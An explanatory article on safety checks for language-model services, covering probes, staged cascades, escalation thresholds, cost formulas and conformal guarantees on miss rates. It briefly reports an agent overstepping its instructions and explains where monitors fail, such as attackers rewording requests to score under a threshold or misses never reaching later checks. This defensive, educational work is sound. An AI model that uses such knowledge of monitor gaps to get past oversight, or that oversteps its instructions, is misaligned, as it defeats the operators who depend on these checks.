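# Safety Checks Scaled to Request Risk, and What Risk Thresholds Can Guarantee

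## Why systems check some requests more closely than others

A safety check made during use is a program that examines a user's request, the response a model is writing, or an action the model is about to take on someone's computer, such as deleting a folder. It can stop or redirect any of these before harm follows. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and test them before release, but they add checks during use because the training does not always work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give this reason for building such checks for Google's language models.

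The simplest design would run the best available checker on everything, but the main objection is cost. A good checker is usually a language model itself, and it has to process the same text as the model it protects. Kramár and colleagues warn that if the two are about equally capable, checking every interaction can double the cost of the service. Smaller checkers need less computing, though still a noticeable amount. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, cites an earlier system that added 23% to the computing.

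Users also wait while a checker runs. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) compares several guard models, which are language models that judge whether text is harmful. The smallest needs about 8 milliseconds per input and 1 gigabyte of memory. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, larger guard models from Meta and Google, take more than 57 milliseconds per input, and another, GuardReasoner, uses up to 78 gigabytes of memory. A checker is slower when it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which unrestricted reasoning added 170.7% to the delay, and reasoning limited to one sentence added 34.9%.

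The checkers that need the least computation are probes, which are very small classifiers that read the protected model's internal activations, the numbers it already computes in order to answer. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues with a 27-billion-parameter model, a probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word). A separate checker with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many.

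Most requests do not need the most resource-intensive checks. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) give the example of an assistant asked to rewrite a meeting note, look up a supplier's current return policy, and carry out an action on a customer's account. A poor rewrite takes the user a minute to fix, while a mistake with the account may result in an action that nobody authorised. They argue that an operator should use computing and human attention where the reduction in risk justifies it, which means considering how bad an error would be as well as how likely it is.

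### What can change with the risk

To decide how closely to check a request, a system usually uses a risk score, which is a number that a checker gives to a request, response or action. The score is higher when harm seems more likely. A score of 2% does not necessarily mean that 2% of such cases are harmful, even though scores often look like probabilities. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system takes additional steps when a score is above it.

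Often the system checks the request again. Escalation means passing a case to a check that uses more resources, or to a person. In a staged check, or cascade, each later check uses more resources than the one before it and runs only on the cases that one escalated. The later check may be a different, larger program or the same model with more time to think. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode that works this way. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a model first gives a one-token verdict on an action and reasons at length only if that verdict is to block.

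Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds instead of one. They accept their probe's result when the score is very low or very high, and send the cases in between, about 8% of the total in one configuration, to a language model. This saves money on obvious cases, but it also means the cheap probe alone classifies some requests as harmful.

A second check can run without delaying the answer. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes using small, fast classifiers to select what a reasoning checker will review. In some circumstances the review runs alongside the conversation, so some unsafe content may reach the user before the review finishes.

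The system can also change which model answers. Under a fallback, a flagged request goes to a less capable model instead of being refused. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users that automated checks run on every request, and that when one flags a request about, say, building malware, an older model may answer in the same conversation, with a notice of the switch. The reasoning is that the stronger model's extra ability is what makes it dangerous, so a weaker model can safely answer much of what the checks flag. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a router with a different purpose, which moves conversations showing signs of acute distress to models better suited to handle them.

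The system can also ask a person, who may be the user or a member of staff. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. OpenAI sends some flagged cases to detailed human review and drops others as low risk, according to its *Our commitment to community safety*.

The bluntest response is to block the request or action outright. For choosing a threshold, the important difference between these responses is how much harm each does when applied to a harmless case by mistake. A second check uses a little computing and may cause a short delay. A fallback gives the user a weaker answer, a human review takes up minutes of somebody's attention, and a refusal leaves the user with nothing.

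### Ten million requests a day

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. The base rate, the share of requests that are harmful, is then 1 in 100,000, or 0.001%. Real base rates vary with the kind of harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, ten times the rate in the example. It also notes that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare.

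A cheap first check scores all 10 million requests. The operator has put the threshold where 5% of traffic scores above it, close to the 5.5% that Cunningham and colleagues report from live traffic, so about 500,000 requests a day go on to a second check. Suppose also that the first check fails to flag one harmful request in every hundred. An average day then looks like this:

| | Escalated | Let through | Total |
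|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 499,901 | 9,499,999 | 9,999,900 |
| All requests | 500,000 | 9,500,000 | 10,000,000 |

The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that the system lets through, which here is 1 in 100, or 1%. Recall is the share that it catches, here 99%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that the check flags, here 499,901 out of 9,999,900, or just under 5%.

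The one missed request per day is an average. If each harmful request independently has a 1% chance of being missed, then none gets through on about 37% of days, and two or more get through on about 26%.

Of the 500,000 escalated requests, 99 are harmful, or about 1 in 5,050. The first check helps, since harm is about twenty times as common among these requests as in overall traffic, but it is still rare. Better recall would hardly change this, because a first check with perfect recall would escalate only one more harmful request. For even half of the escalated requests to be harmful, the check would have to cut its false alarms from 499,901 to 99, a false alarm rate of about 0.001%, without losing any recall.

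Most escalated requests can be harmless even when the base rate is higher. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) studies staged checks for attacks on websites, a different task from screening a chatbot's users but with the same structure. It projects its test results onto a service with 10 million requests a day, 10,000 of them attacks, a hundred times the share in the example above. With the commercial model Jev as the first check, 60,507 requests a day go to the slower check. Jev misses 248 attacks, so at most 9,752 of the escalated requests are attacks, and at least five in six are harmless.

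### Why a first check can afford so many false alarms

Whether a service can tolerate 499,901 false alarms a day depends on what it does after each one. If the first check refused every request it flagged, it would refuse about 5,000 ordinary requests for each harmful one it caught. No operator would accept that, so they would have to raise the threshold until there were few enough refusals, which would lower recall.

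If the first check only escalates, each false alarm triggers one extra run of the second check, and the user may never notice. Cunningham and colleagues base their design on this. The first check can flag a larger share of traffic without causing a refusal each time, so it does not have to be very precise, and a weaker model that uses less compute can run it.

Now give the second check some error rates of its own. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests that reach it, and misses 5% of the harmful ones. About 5,000 harmless requests a day now end in refusal, which is 0.05% of traffic, the same refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues report for their finished system. (That 1% is harder to achieve than it may look. The harmless requests in the pile are the ones that already looked risky, so a checker with a 1% false alarm rate on ordinary traffic would probably do worse here.)

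The second check catches about 94 of the 99 harmful requests, so the two checks together let through about six a day, compared with one for the first check alone. Their combined recall is the product of their individual recalls, 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94, because a later check can't recover a request that an earlier one let pass. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic found that adding the reasoning step cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of real cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions.

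In return, the operator saves computing. Suppose one run of the second check takes one unit of computing and one run of the first check takes a hundredth of a unit. Running the second check on every request would take 10 million units a day. The staged version takes 100,000 units for the first check and 500,000 for the second, or 6% as much in total. In general, the staged version uses a fraction *c* + *e* of the computing needed to run the second check on everything, where *c* is the computing for one run of the first check divided by that for one run of the second, and *e* is the share of requests escalated.

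Developers work hard to reduce the compute used by the first check because it can make up most of the total. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first check used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The total was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second check on everything. Staging saved a little over half, and the first check accounted for about 77% of what remained. Replacing the first check with a probe reduces *c* almost to zero.

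Even low prices per check add up over millions of requests. Kisielewicz and colleagues calculate that using a commercial model for the first check on 10 million web requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year with Jev and $614,000 with Clef, a competing model from Cloudflare, before any second check. If 5% of requests go on to a second check, that check becomes the larger expense once each run costs more than 20 times as much as a run of the first. OpenAI, which also uses small classifiers to decide what its reasoning checker reviews, says that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing in some launches.

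### Three questions about the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also sends more harmless ones to the second check, so the best threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with an extra check. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for Gemini, they gave a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a percentage point of misses. The heavier weight makes sense because a percentage point of false alarms in the example is about 100,000 requests a day, while a percentage point of misses is only one.

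What a threshold can guarantee depends on the miss rate. The example assumed a rate of 1%, but a real operator has to estimate it from labelled cases, and a random sample of a million requests would contain only about ten harmful ones, too few for a reliable estimate. Running the system does not provide the missing data either. Kisielewicz and colleagues point out that an attack the first check closes as harmless is never examined further, so the misses do not appear in the second check's results.

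Attackers and budget pressure can both undermine the promised miss rate. An estimate from labelled cases describes harmful requests like those in the labelled set. An attacker can reword a request until it scores below the threshold and then reuse the same trick, so the misses are no longer independent accidents at a rate of one a day. Even without an attacker, an operator trying to save money can let more harmful requests through. Raising the threshold so that 1% of traffic goes to the second check instead of 5% cuts spending on that check by four-fifths. The operator sees the saving on the next bill but has no comparable record of the additional harmful requests that got through.

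## Theory: when a further check is worth its cost

An operator can compare the money saved by a higher threshold with the extra harm only if both are in the same units, so we assume for now that every harm has a price. A request is harmful with probability *p*, and a harmful request that gets through causes a loss *L*. A further check costs *c* dollars to run, catches a share *r* of harmful requests (its recall) and flags a share *f* of harmless ones (its false alarm rate). Blocking a harmless request costs *b*.

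Letting the request through unchecked has an expected cost of *pL*. Running the check costs *c*, plus *p*(1 − *r*)*L* for the harm it misses, plus (1 − *p*)*fb* for the harmless requests it blocks. Checking is therefore the cheaper choice when

*pL* > *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fb*

and moving the terms with *p* to one side gives the threshold:

*p* > (*c* + *fb*) / (*rL* + *fb*)

If the loss is $10,000, the check costs $0.002, its recall is 0.9, its false alarm rate is 0.01 and each wrongly blocked request costs $1, then the numerator is $0.012 and the denominator is $9,000.01. The check is therefore worth running on any request with more than about a 1.3 in a million chance of being harmful.

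That threshold is very low. In the service with 10 million requests a day, the average request has a 10 in a million chance of being harmful, which is high enough that an operator who can't tell requests apart should check them all. A cheap first check lets the operator be more selective. The 500,000 requests it escalates have an average chance of 198 in a million of being harmful, compared with about 0.1 in a million for the 9.5 million it lets through.

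If the computing cost of the check is ten times as high, $0.02 per request, the threshold rises to about 3.3 in a million. This is only two and a half times the original threshold because false alarms made up most of the original cost, at $0.01 per request compared with $0.002 for computing. Halving the false alarm rate would lower the original threshold to about 0.8 in a million, while eliminating the computing cost would lower it only to 1.1 in a million.

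The cost *c* should also include delay. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, suggest that a minute's wait might cost about $1 when a hospital uses a language model to take notes. At that price one second costs 1.7 cents, so a check that takes a second costs almost ten times as much in total as its computing alone.

### What a fixed budget does to the threshold

Operators often have a fixed sum to spend on checks, which may not cover every check worth running. Checking a request brings a net benefit of *p*(*rL* + *fb*) − *fb* − *c*, and the operator wants the largest total benefit that the budget allows. The standard method is to add a Lagrange multiplier, an extra charge λ on every dollar of the budget used, and raise it until the remaining checks fit the budget. A request is then worth checking when

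*p* > ((1 + λ)*c* + *fb*) / (*rL* + *fb*)

This is the earlier formula with (1 + λ)*c* in place of *c*, so a tighter budget has the same effect as a more expensive check. With λ = 9, the $0.002 check is treated as if it cost $0.02, and the threshold is again 3.3 in a million. The multiplier λ is also the net gain from adding a dollar to the budget. At that threshold, another dollar would pay for 500 checks, which would prevent about $10 of expected loss after allowing for false alarms, a net gain of $9. λ rises if traffic grows and the budget does not.

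Work on classifiers in general has reached the same equivalence. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under mild assumptions, capping the share of cases sent to a second model is equivalent to applying some fixed penalty to each case sent. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares a penalty for each case the classifier declines to decide, a ceiling on its error rate among the cases it decides, and a minimum share of cases it must decide. All three lead to a threshold on the expected loss. The only complication arises when many cases fall exactly at the threshold, because the operator may then have to pick some of them at random to use up the allowance.

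### Why a threshold on probability is the best rule

A more elaborate rule cannot do better than a threshold with the same information, as Neyman and Pearson (1933) showed in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They studied how to choose between two explanations of some data when either choice may be wrong. For a safety check, the explanations are that a request is harmless or that it is harmful. They fixed the rate of one error, here the false alarm rate, and looked for the rule that made the other error, missing a harmful request, least often.

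By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the rule with the highest recall for a given false alarm rate flags every request whose likelihood ratio is above some number *t*. This ratio is the probability of seeing the request's text among harmful requests, divided by the probability of seeing it among harmless ones.

The proof compares the ratio rule with any rival rule that has the same false alarm rate, setting aside the requests that both flag. The requests that only the ratio rule flags and those that only the rival flags contain equal shares of all harmless traffic. In the first group, every ratio is above *t*, so the group's share of harmful traffic is more than *t* times its share of harmless traffic. In the second, every ratio is *t* or less, so the group's share of harmful traffic is at most *t* times the same harmless share. The rival therefore cannot catch more harmful requests than the ratio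 rule.

Cosma Shalizi's *The Shadow Price of Power* (2009) gives the economic version. Flagging one more kind of request increases recall but uses up some of the false-alarm allowance. The likelihood ratio is the recall gained per unit of allowance used, so the best plan is to flag the kinds with the highest ratios first and continue until the allowance runs out. The ratio at that point, *t*, is the shadow price of the allowance, just as λ is the shadow price of a budget.

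By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a request is harmful equal its likelihood ratio times the odds for requests in general. A higher ratio always means a higher probability of harm, so a threshold on the true probability selects the same requests as a threshold on the ratio. If 1 in 100,000 requests is harmful, a probability threshold of 1.3 in a million corresponds to a ratio of about 0.13. At the prices above, the check is therefore worth running even on a request whose wording is seven times as typical of harmless requests as of harmful ones.

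The lemma depends only on how the risk score orders requests. A score that ranks requests in the same order as their true probabilities gives the same recall at every false alarm rate as the true probabilities would, even if its values are wrong. The cost formula requires more than the correct order, because an operator who wants to set the threshold at 1.3 in a million has to know which score corresponds to that probability.

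The lemma also assumes a single, known alternative to "harmless". Neyman and Pearson gave an example with two alternatives in which the best rule for detecting one was not the best for the other. A service that has to detect both fraud and malware has the same problem. It can combine them into one alternative if it knows how common each is, but the best rule then changes whenever their proportions do. If the two harms also differ in severity, the operator should rank requests by expected loss instead of by the total probability of harm.

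The mathematics does not determine how many false alarms to accept. Neyman and Pearson compared this choice to asking whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one, and wrote that the balance "must be left to the investigator".

### Pass, defer or block

The formula so far compares a further check with letting the request through, but a system can also block the request immediately. The classic rule for a classifier that can either decide a case or hand it on comes from Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. The classifier should hand the case on when the expected cost of deciding it now is greater than the cost of handing it on. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow with a 1957 solution that also covered a cap on the share of cases handed on.

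*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) expresses Chow's rule for two possible verdicts as a pair of thresholds. If either kind of error has a loss of 1 and deferring a request has a loss of 0.2, the classifier passes requests with a probability of harm below 20%, blocks those above 80% and defers the rest.

Chow's rule charges the same amount for every deferral. A second check that makes mistakes costs more on the riskier requests, because it will let some of the harmful ones through. Blocking at once costs (1 − *p*)*b*, and comparing this with the cost of checking gives an upper threshold. Blocking is cheaper when

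*p* > (*b*(1 − *f*) − *c*) / ((1 − *r*)*L* + *b*(1 − *f*))

With the original numbers this is about 1 in 1,000. The operator should pass requests below 1.3 in a million, check those between the thresholds, and refuse anything riskier than 1 in 1,000 without checking it, although nearly all the requests just above that line are harmless. Checking those requests isn't worthwhile because the check misses one harmful request in ten. At 1 chance in 1,000 of a $10,000 loss, those misses cost about $1 per request on average, as much as a wrong refusal. Someone who finds this rule absurd probably thinks a wrong refusal costs far more than $1. If it costs $50, the thresholds rise to about 56 in a million and 4.7%.

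Doctors have used the same pair of thresholds for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived one probability of disease below which a doctor should neither test nor treat, and another above which the doctor should treat without testing. As a test becomes more expensive, the two thresholds move towards each other until they meet, and above that price nobody should have the test. Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, calculated this maximum price for rural Burkina Faso. It was €0.44 for a child under five in the rainy season, while the test cost €0.71.

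The most worth paying for a safety check is (*r* − *f*) × *Lb* / (*L* + *b*), which is about 89 cents with the original numbers. A reviewer paid $30 an hour costs that much in less than two minutes. So if a wrong refusal costs only $1, human review with the same error rates is hardly ever worth paying for. It makes sense where a wrong refusal is expensive, or where people are much more accurate than the automated check.

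### Cost and recall of the whole sequence

If the second check costs $0.002, the two-stage system in the example costs $1,200 a day, compared with $20,000 for running the second check on every request. In longer sequences, each later check adds cost and delay only for the requests that reach it.

If the first check can only pass or defer requests, the recall of the sequence is the product of the two checks' recalls. If it can also block requests, the sequence catches the harmful requests that the first check blocks, plus the deferred ones that the second check catches. For example, suppose the first check receives 100 harmful requests, blocks 30, defers 69 and misses one, and the second check catches 95% of what it receives. Together they catch 30 + 0.95 × 69, or about 96. If the first check had deferred all 99 instead, they would have caught about 94.

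Multiplying the two checks' recalls gives their exact combined recall only if the second check's recall is measured on harmful requests that the first check escalated. Developers often measure each check separately on all harmful requests, and multiplying those figures assumes that the checks' misses are independent. Under that assumption, two checks that each catch 80% of harmful requests would catch 64% in sequence. The true figure could be as low as 60% if they never miss the same request, or as high as 80% if they miss exactly the same ones.

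### When the second check is no better than the first

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the best rule is to defer a case to a second model when that model's chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the cost of deferring. Many staged systems instead defer when the first model's confidence is low, a rule that leaves out how likely the second model is to be right.

Suppose deferring a request to a second check is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct verdict by at least 5 percentage points. Each check is 60% likely to be right about a message full of coded slang, because the slang is new to both. On a question about network security, the first check is 80% likely to be right and the second 99%. A rule based only on the first check's uncertainty would defer the slang message before the security question. But the second check would add 19 points on the security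 question and none on the slang message, so only the security question is worth deferring.

Deferring on uncertainty alone works well when the second model is equally reliable on every case, because it then helps most on the cases where the first model is weak. Jitkrittum and colleagues identify several situations where this can fail. The second model may be a specialist that is good at only some kinds of case. The labels may be noisy, so that neither model can do better than chance on some cases. This is likely for borderline requests that human raters disagree on. The cases in use may also differ from those in training, which can make the first model's confidence misleading.

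In the cost formula, *r* and *f* therefore depend on the kind of request. If the second check catches only 30% of harmful messages in coded slang and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones, the threshold for such messages is about 67 in a million, fifty times the original.

The operator cannot apply the best rule directly, because measuring the second model's confidence on a case requires running that model, and the rule is supposed to save that computation. Jitkrittum and colleagues instead run both models on labelled examples and train a small additional model to predict where the second one will help.

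*Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study using remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for each class can then do better.

### Harms that nobody can price

All of these formulas need a value for *L*. Zellinger and Thomson would express every kind of failure in dollars. They define the price of an error as the compensation that would leave the organisation using the model indifferent to the error. For example, they estimate the price of a wrong medical diagnosis from malpractice payouts of about $500,000 and a rate of about one lawsuit per 1,500 diagnostic errors, which gives $333 per error.

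That is an estimate of what errors cost the provider. The patients in the other 1,499 cases may have suffered as well, but their injuries count for nothing in the calculation. Abbas and colleagues warn against this in their RADE framework. They want the loss to include damage to everyone affected, and they put a price only on failures for which a common unit is defensible, such as a refund issued by mistake or wasted staff time. Their objective, with everything in money, is to maximise

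value of correctly completed requests − (computing + retries + human review + sum of *p* × *L* over the priced failures)

They subtract cost from value because a ratio of value to cost would favour systems that do very little very cheaply. In their example, one system completes 20% of requests and costs $0.01 per request, another completes 90% and costs $0.10 per request, and each correct completion is worth $1. The ratio favours the first system, 20 to 9, even though the second yields more net value per request, $0.80 compared with $0.19.

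The operator sets a maximum probability for each kind of severe failure, such as a serious clinical error or the disclosure of sensitive personal data, instead of including these failures in the sum. The operator also sets limits on delay, exposure of private data and computing capacity. Only systems that meet every limit are compared on net value, so savings elsewhere cannot make up for exceeding a limit.

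Zellinger and Thomson show that, under some regularity conditions, any set of prices leads to the same choice as some set of limits, and vice versa. But the two approaches respond differently when circumstances change. If checks become ten times as expensive, an operator using prices raises the threshold and lets more harm through, while an operator using limits keeps harm at the same level and spends more on checks.

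Suppose that one request in a billion seeks real help with a mass-casualty attack, or one every 100 days in the example service, and that nobody can say whether the damage would be $100 million or $1 trillion. The operator should still run the $0.002 check on every request, because even the lowest figure gives a threshold of about 0.13 in a billion, well below the average risk. Zellinger and Thomson recommend trying a range of prices because the best choice often stays the same across much of the range.

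It is harder to decide whether human review is worth its cost. If reviewers read all 500,000 escalated requests a day at $5 each, the operator pays $250 million for each harmful request the reviewers see. That is too much if an attack costs $100 million and clearly worth it if an attack costs $1 trillion, so the decision depends on the cost of an attack, which nobody knows.

Suppose instead that the operator sets a limit of one successful request of this kind every ten years, on average. The service would receive about 36 in that time, so it has to catch at least 97% of them. The two-stage system in the example catches 94%, and running its second check on everything would catch 95%. Neither is enough, so the operator has to find a better check or stop offering the capability. The operator can reach this conclusion without a value for *L*, but choosing a limit of one in ten years over one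 in a hundred is also a judgement about how much safety is worth. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that operators should not set the limits alone, because operators benefit from loose ones, and should at least publish the limits with reasons.

Another weakness of RADE is that severe failures never enter the sum. A system that allows one attack in ten years therefore gets the same credit for safety as one that allows one in a hundred years, and the cheaper system scores better. An operator who follows the framework literally will keep cutting costs until the risk reaches the limit.

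Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has a rule that avoids this. HSE does use prices. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001, with higher values for risks that people particularly fear, and relied on qualitative estimates where pricing was impractical. But its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* also describes a region of risk that is simply unacceptable. The legal test in *ALARP "at a glance"* comes from a 1949 court judgment about a coal mine, and it excuses an employer from a safety measure only if the measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

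In the example, a rule of this kind would make the operator meet the 97% requirement and then keep adding checks until the next one cost far more than it could plausibly be worth. The operator would have to run the $0.002 check on every request, because it is worth its cost at any price in the range. The operator could argue against human review of all 500,000 escalated requests, but would have to show that $250 million was grossly too much to pay for a chance to stop one attack.

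## Theory: what a threshold set on labelled data can guarantee

An operator who wants to catch at least 97% of harmful requests can choose a threshold by running the check on labelled examples and counting the misses at each threshold. But a threshold that misses 3% of the harmful examples may miss 5% of next month's harmful requests, because the examples happened to be easy. This is especially likely if the operator tries many thresholds and keeps the one that uses the least compute among those that look good enough. Risk control means choosing the threshold by a rule that accounts for chance variation in the examples, so that an error rate is provably below a stated limit.

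Risk control needs threshold-setting data (usually called the calibration set in papers), which are labelled cases that the operator keeps out of the checker's training. The proofs also assume exchangeability, meaning that if someone shuffled the threshold-setting cases together with future ones, nobody could tell which were which. Random draws from the same traffic satisfy this assumption, but last year's requests and this year's usually don't. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* that the checker's training data can come from anywhere, as long as the threshold-setting data match the cases in use.

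For a limit on the miss rate, only the harmful labelled examples have to match the harmful requests the service receives. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses this version of the assumption for agents, which are language models that take actions with tools. Under this assumption, ordinary traffic can double without affecting the guarantee. If harmful requests double in number but stay the same in kind, the miss rate also stays the same, although twice as many get through.

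### The average-case rule

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give the simplest rule. The operator runs the check on *n* harmful examples and works out what share of them it would miss at each threshold. The operator then picks the highest threshold, which is the least cautious one, for which

*n*/(*n* + 1) × observed miss rate + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ limit

The left side equals (misses + 1)/(*n* + 1), which is what the miss rate would be if the operator added one more example and the check missed it. The operator keeps this rate within the limit. With 999 examples and a limit of 1%, the check may miss nine of them, so the operator sets the threshold just below the tenth-lowest score.

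The check misses a new harmful request only if the request scores below the tenth-lowest example, which would put it among the ten lowest of the 1,000 cases, counting itself. By exchangeability, the new request is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so the chance of a miss is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

The general proof covers losses that vary in size as well as simple misses. An operator who knew the new case's loss could set the threshold using all *n* + 1 cases. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new case's expected loss at that threshold would equal the average over all the cases, which is within the limit. A real operator doesn't know the new loss and assumes the worst possible value, so the resulting threshold is at least as cautious. The limit therefore still holds, as long as more caution never increases the loss.

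More data is needed when some losses are large, because the added term becomes *B*/(*n* + 1), where *B* is the worst possible loss. If an ordinary miss counts as 1 and the worst kind counts as 100, keeping the average loss per harmful request at or below 0.01 takes at least 9,999 examples, compared with 99 if every miss counts as 1.

This guarantee holds however poor the score is. If a checker scored requests at random, the rule would still hold the miss rate to 1% by flagging about 99% of all traffic. In the service with 10 million requests a day, that would mean 9.9 million escalations instead of 500,000. A better score meets the same guarantee with fewer escalations.

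The rule also lets the average miss rate come close to the limit so that the operator can run fewer checks. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that for yes-or-no losses and continuous scores, the gap is at most 1/(*n* + 1).

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over possible sets of threshold-setting data as well as over new requests. But an operator usually has only one set of data. With 99 examples and no misses, the rule meets a 1% limit on average, yet for about 37% of such sets the true miss rate at the chosen threshold is above 1%, and for about 5% it is above 3%. More data make the excess smaller but not rarer. With 999 examples, the true rate is above 1% for about 46% of sets, though typically by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

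### A guarantee for all but a few samples

Bates and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee. The operator chooses a limit on the miss rate and a failure probability δ, such as 5%. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method produces a threshold whose true miss rate is within the limit.

For each threshold, the operator calculates an upper confidence bound that the true miss rate exceeds with probability at most δ. The operator then picks the highest threshold such that the bound is below the limit at that threshold and every lower one. Trying many thresholds does not weaken the guarantee, because the miss rate never rises as the threshold falls. The operator can choose a threshold that is too high only if the bound is also below the limit at the threshold where the true miss rate equals the limit, and the probability of that is at most δ.

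*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes δ as the chance of drawing a bad sample for setting the threshold. An operator who draws a bad sample has a bad threshold every day until someone sets a new one, so a 5% failure probability doesn't mean that the guarantee fails on one day in twenty.

If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent harmful examples is (1 − *m*)^*n*. For a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, the operator needs 0.99^*n* to be at most 0.05, which takes 299 examples. The table gives the minimum number of harmful examples for several limits:

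| Limit on the miss rate | Average-case rule, no misses | 95% confidence, no misses | 95% confidence, one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

With 999 examples and a limit of 1%, the average-case rule allows nine misses and the 95% rule allows four.

These numbers use the exact binomial bound, which Bates and colleagues recommend when each case is either a miss or a catch. A simple version of Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any loss between 0 and 1, would require 14,979 examples instead of 299. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) apply both kinds of guarantee to a monitor that reads a response as the model writes it. They suggest the high-confidence version when a single safety violation would be serious and the operator has enough data.

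### Finding enough harmful examples

At the example service's base rate, an operator would have to label about 30 million randomly chosen requests to find 299 harmful ones, and about 300 million to find 2,995.

Certifying a check is harder still for mass-casualty requests. Showing with 95% confidence that it catches at least 97% of them takes 99 examples with no misses. The service receives one every 100 days, so collecting 99 would take 27 years.

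Operators therefore use requests written by testers or generated by models. The resulting guarantee applies to real attackers only if these requests are as difficult for the check as real ones, and more test data cannot show whether they are.

With too few examples, the only threshold that satisfies the average-case rule is the one that flags everything. Ray tested 23 checkers on a dataset with 35 harmful instructions, using half of those instructions at a time to set the threshold. A 5% limit requires at least 19 examples and each half had 17 or 18, so every checker had to block everything.

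### Error rates that can rise as the check gets stricter

Both methods rely on the fact that lowering the threshold never lets more harmful requests through. Some other error rates can rise when the threshold is lowered. One is the share of harmful requests among those that pass, which an operator may want to limit because the model answers these requests without a further check. In the example service, 9.5 million requests pass each day and one is harmful. If the operator lowers the threshold and escalates another million requests, all harmless, the share rises from 1 in 9.5 million to 1 in 8.5 million.

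The average-case rule can fail badly for error rates like this. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a case where the average loss comes arbitrarily close to the worst possible value. Their fix replaces each example's loss at a threshold with its highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can overstate the risk. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this fix with applying the same correction only to the average loss. That version overstates the risk less, but its guarantee holds only as the amount of data grows without limit.

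*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a different method, which works however the error rate changes with the threshold. The operator lists candidate thresholds before looking at the data, then tests for each one the hypothesis that its error rate is above the limit. The p-value is the probability of seeing so few errors if that hypothesis were true, and the operator certifies the threshold if the p-value is small enough.

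Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance, so the operator has to correct for it. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, certifying a 1% error rate at 95% confidence then takes 757 cases with no errors instead of 299. Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The operator fixes an order in advance, usually from the strictest threshold to the loosest, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The operator can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ.

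After testing, the operator can deploy any certified threshold, including the cheapest one on the same data. The same approach is useful for comparing checkers. If an operator tries ten checkers on one set of examples and keeps the best, there are more chances for a checker to do well by luck, so the operator should include all ten in the list of candidates.

The p-value for the share of harm among passed requests uses only those requests. Their number depends on the threshold and on chance, which is why *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes this kind of ratio as harder to certify than an ordinary average.

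*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the ratio by limiting the share of all cases in which the system releases a bad answer. This share can only fall as the gate becomes stricter. The method works well for common errors such as false answers, but for rare harms an operator has to choose the limit carefully. In the example service, only 0.001% of requests are harmful, so a system with no checks would already satisfy a limit of 1%. To meet a limit of 1 in 10 million with the average-case rule, the operator would need at least 9,999,999 labelled requests drawn from all traffic. Limiting the miss rate is more practical for rare harms because it uses only harmful examples.

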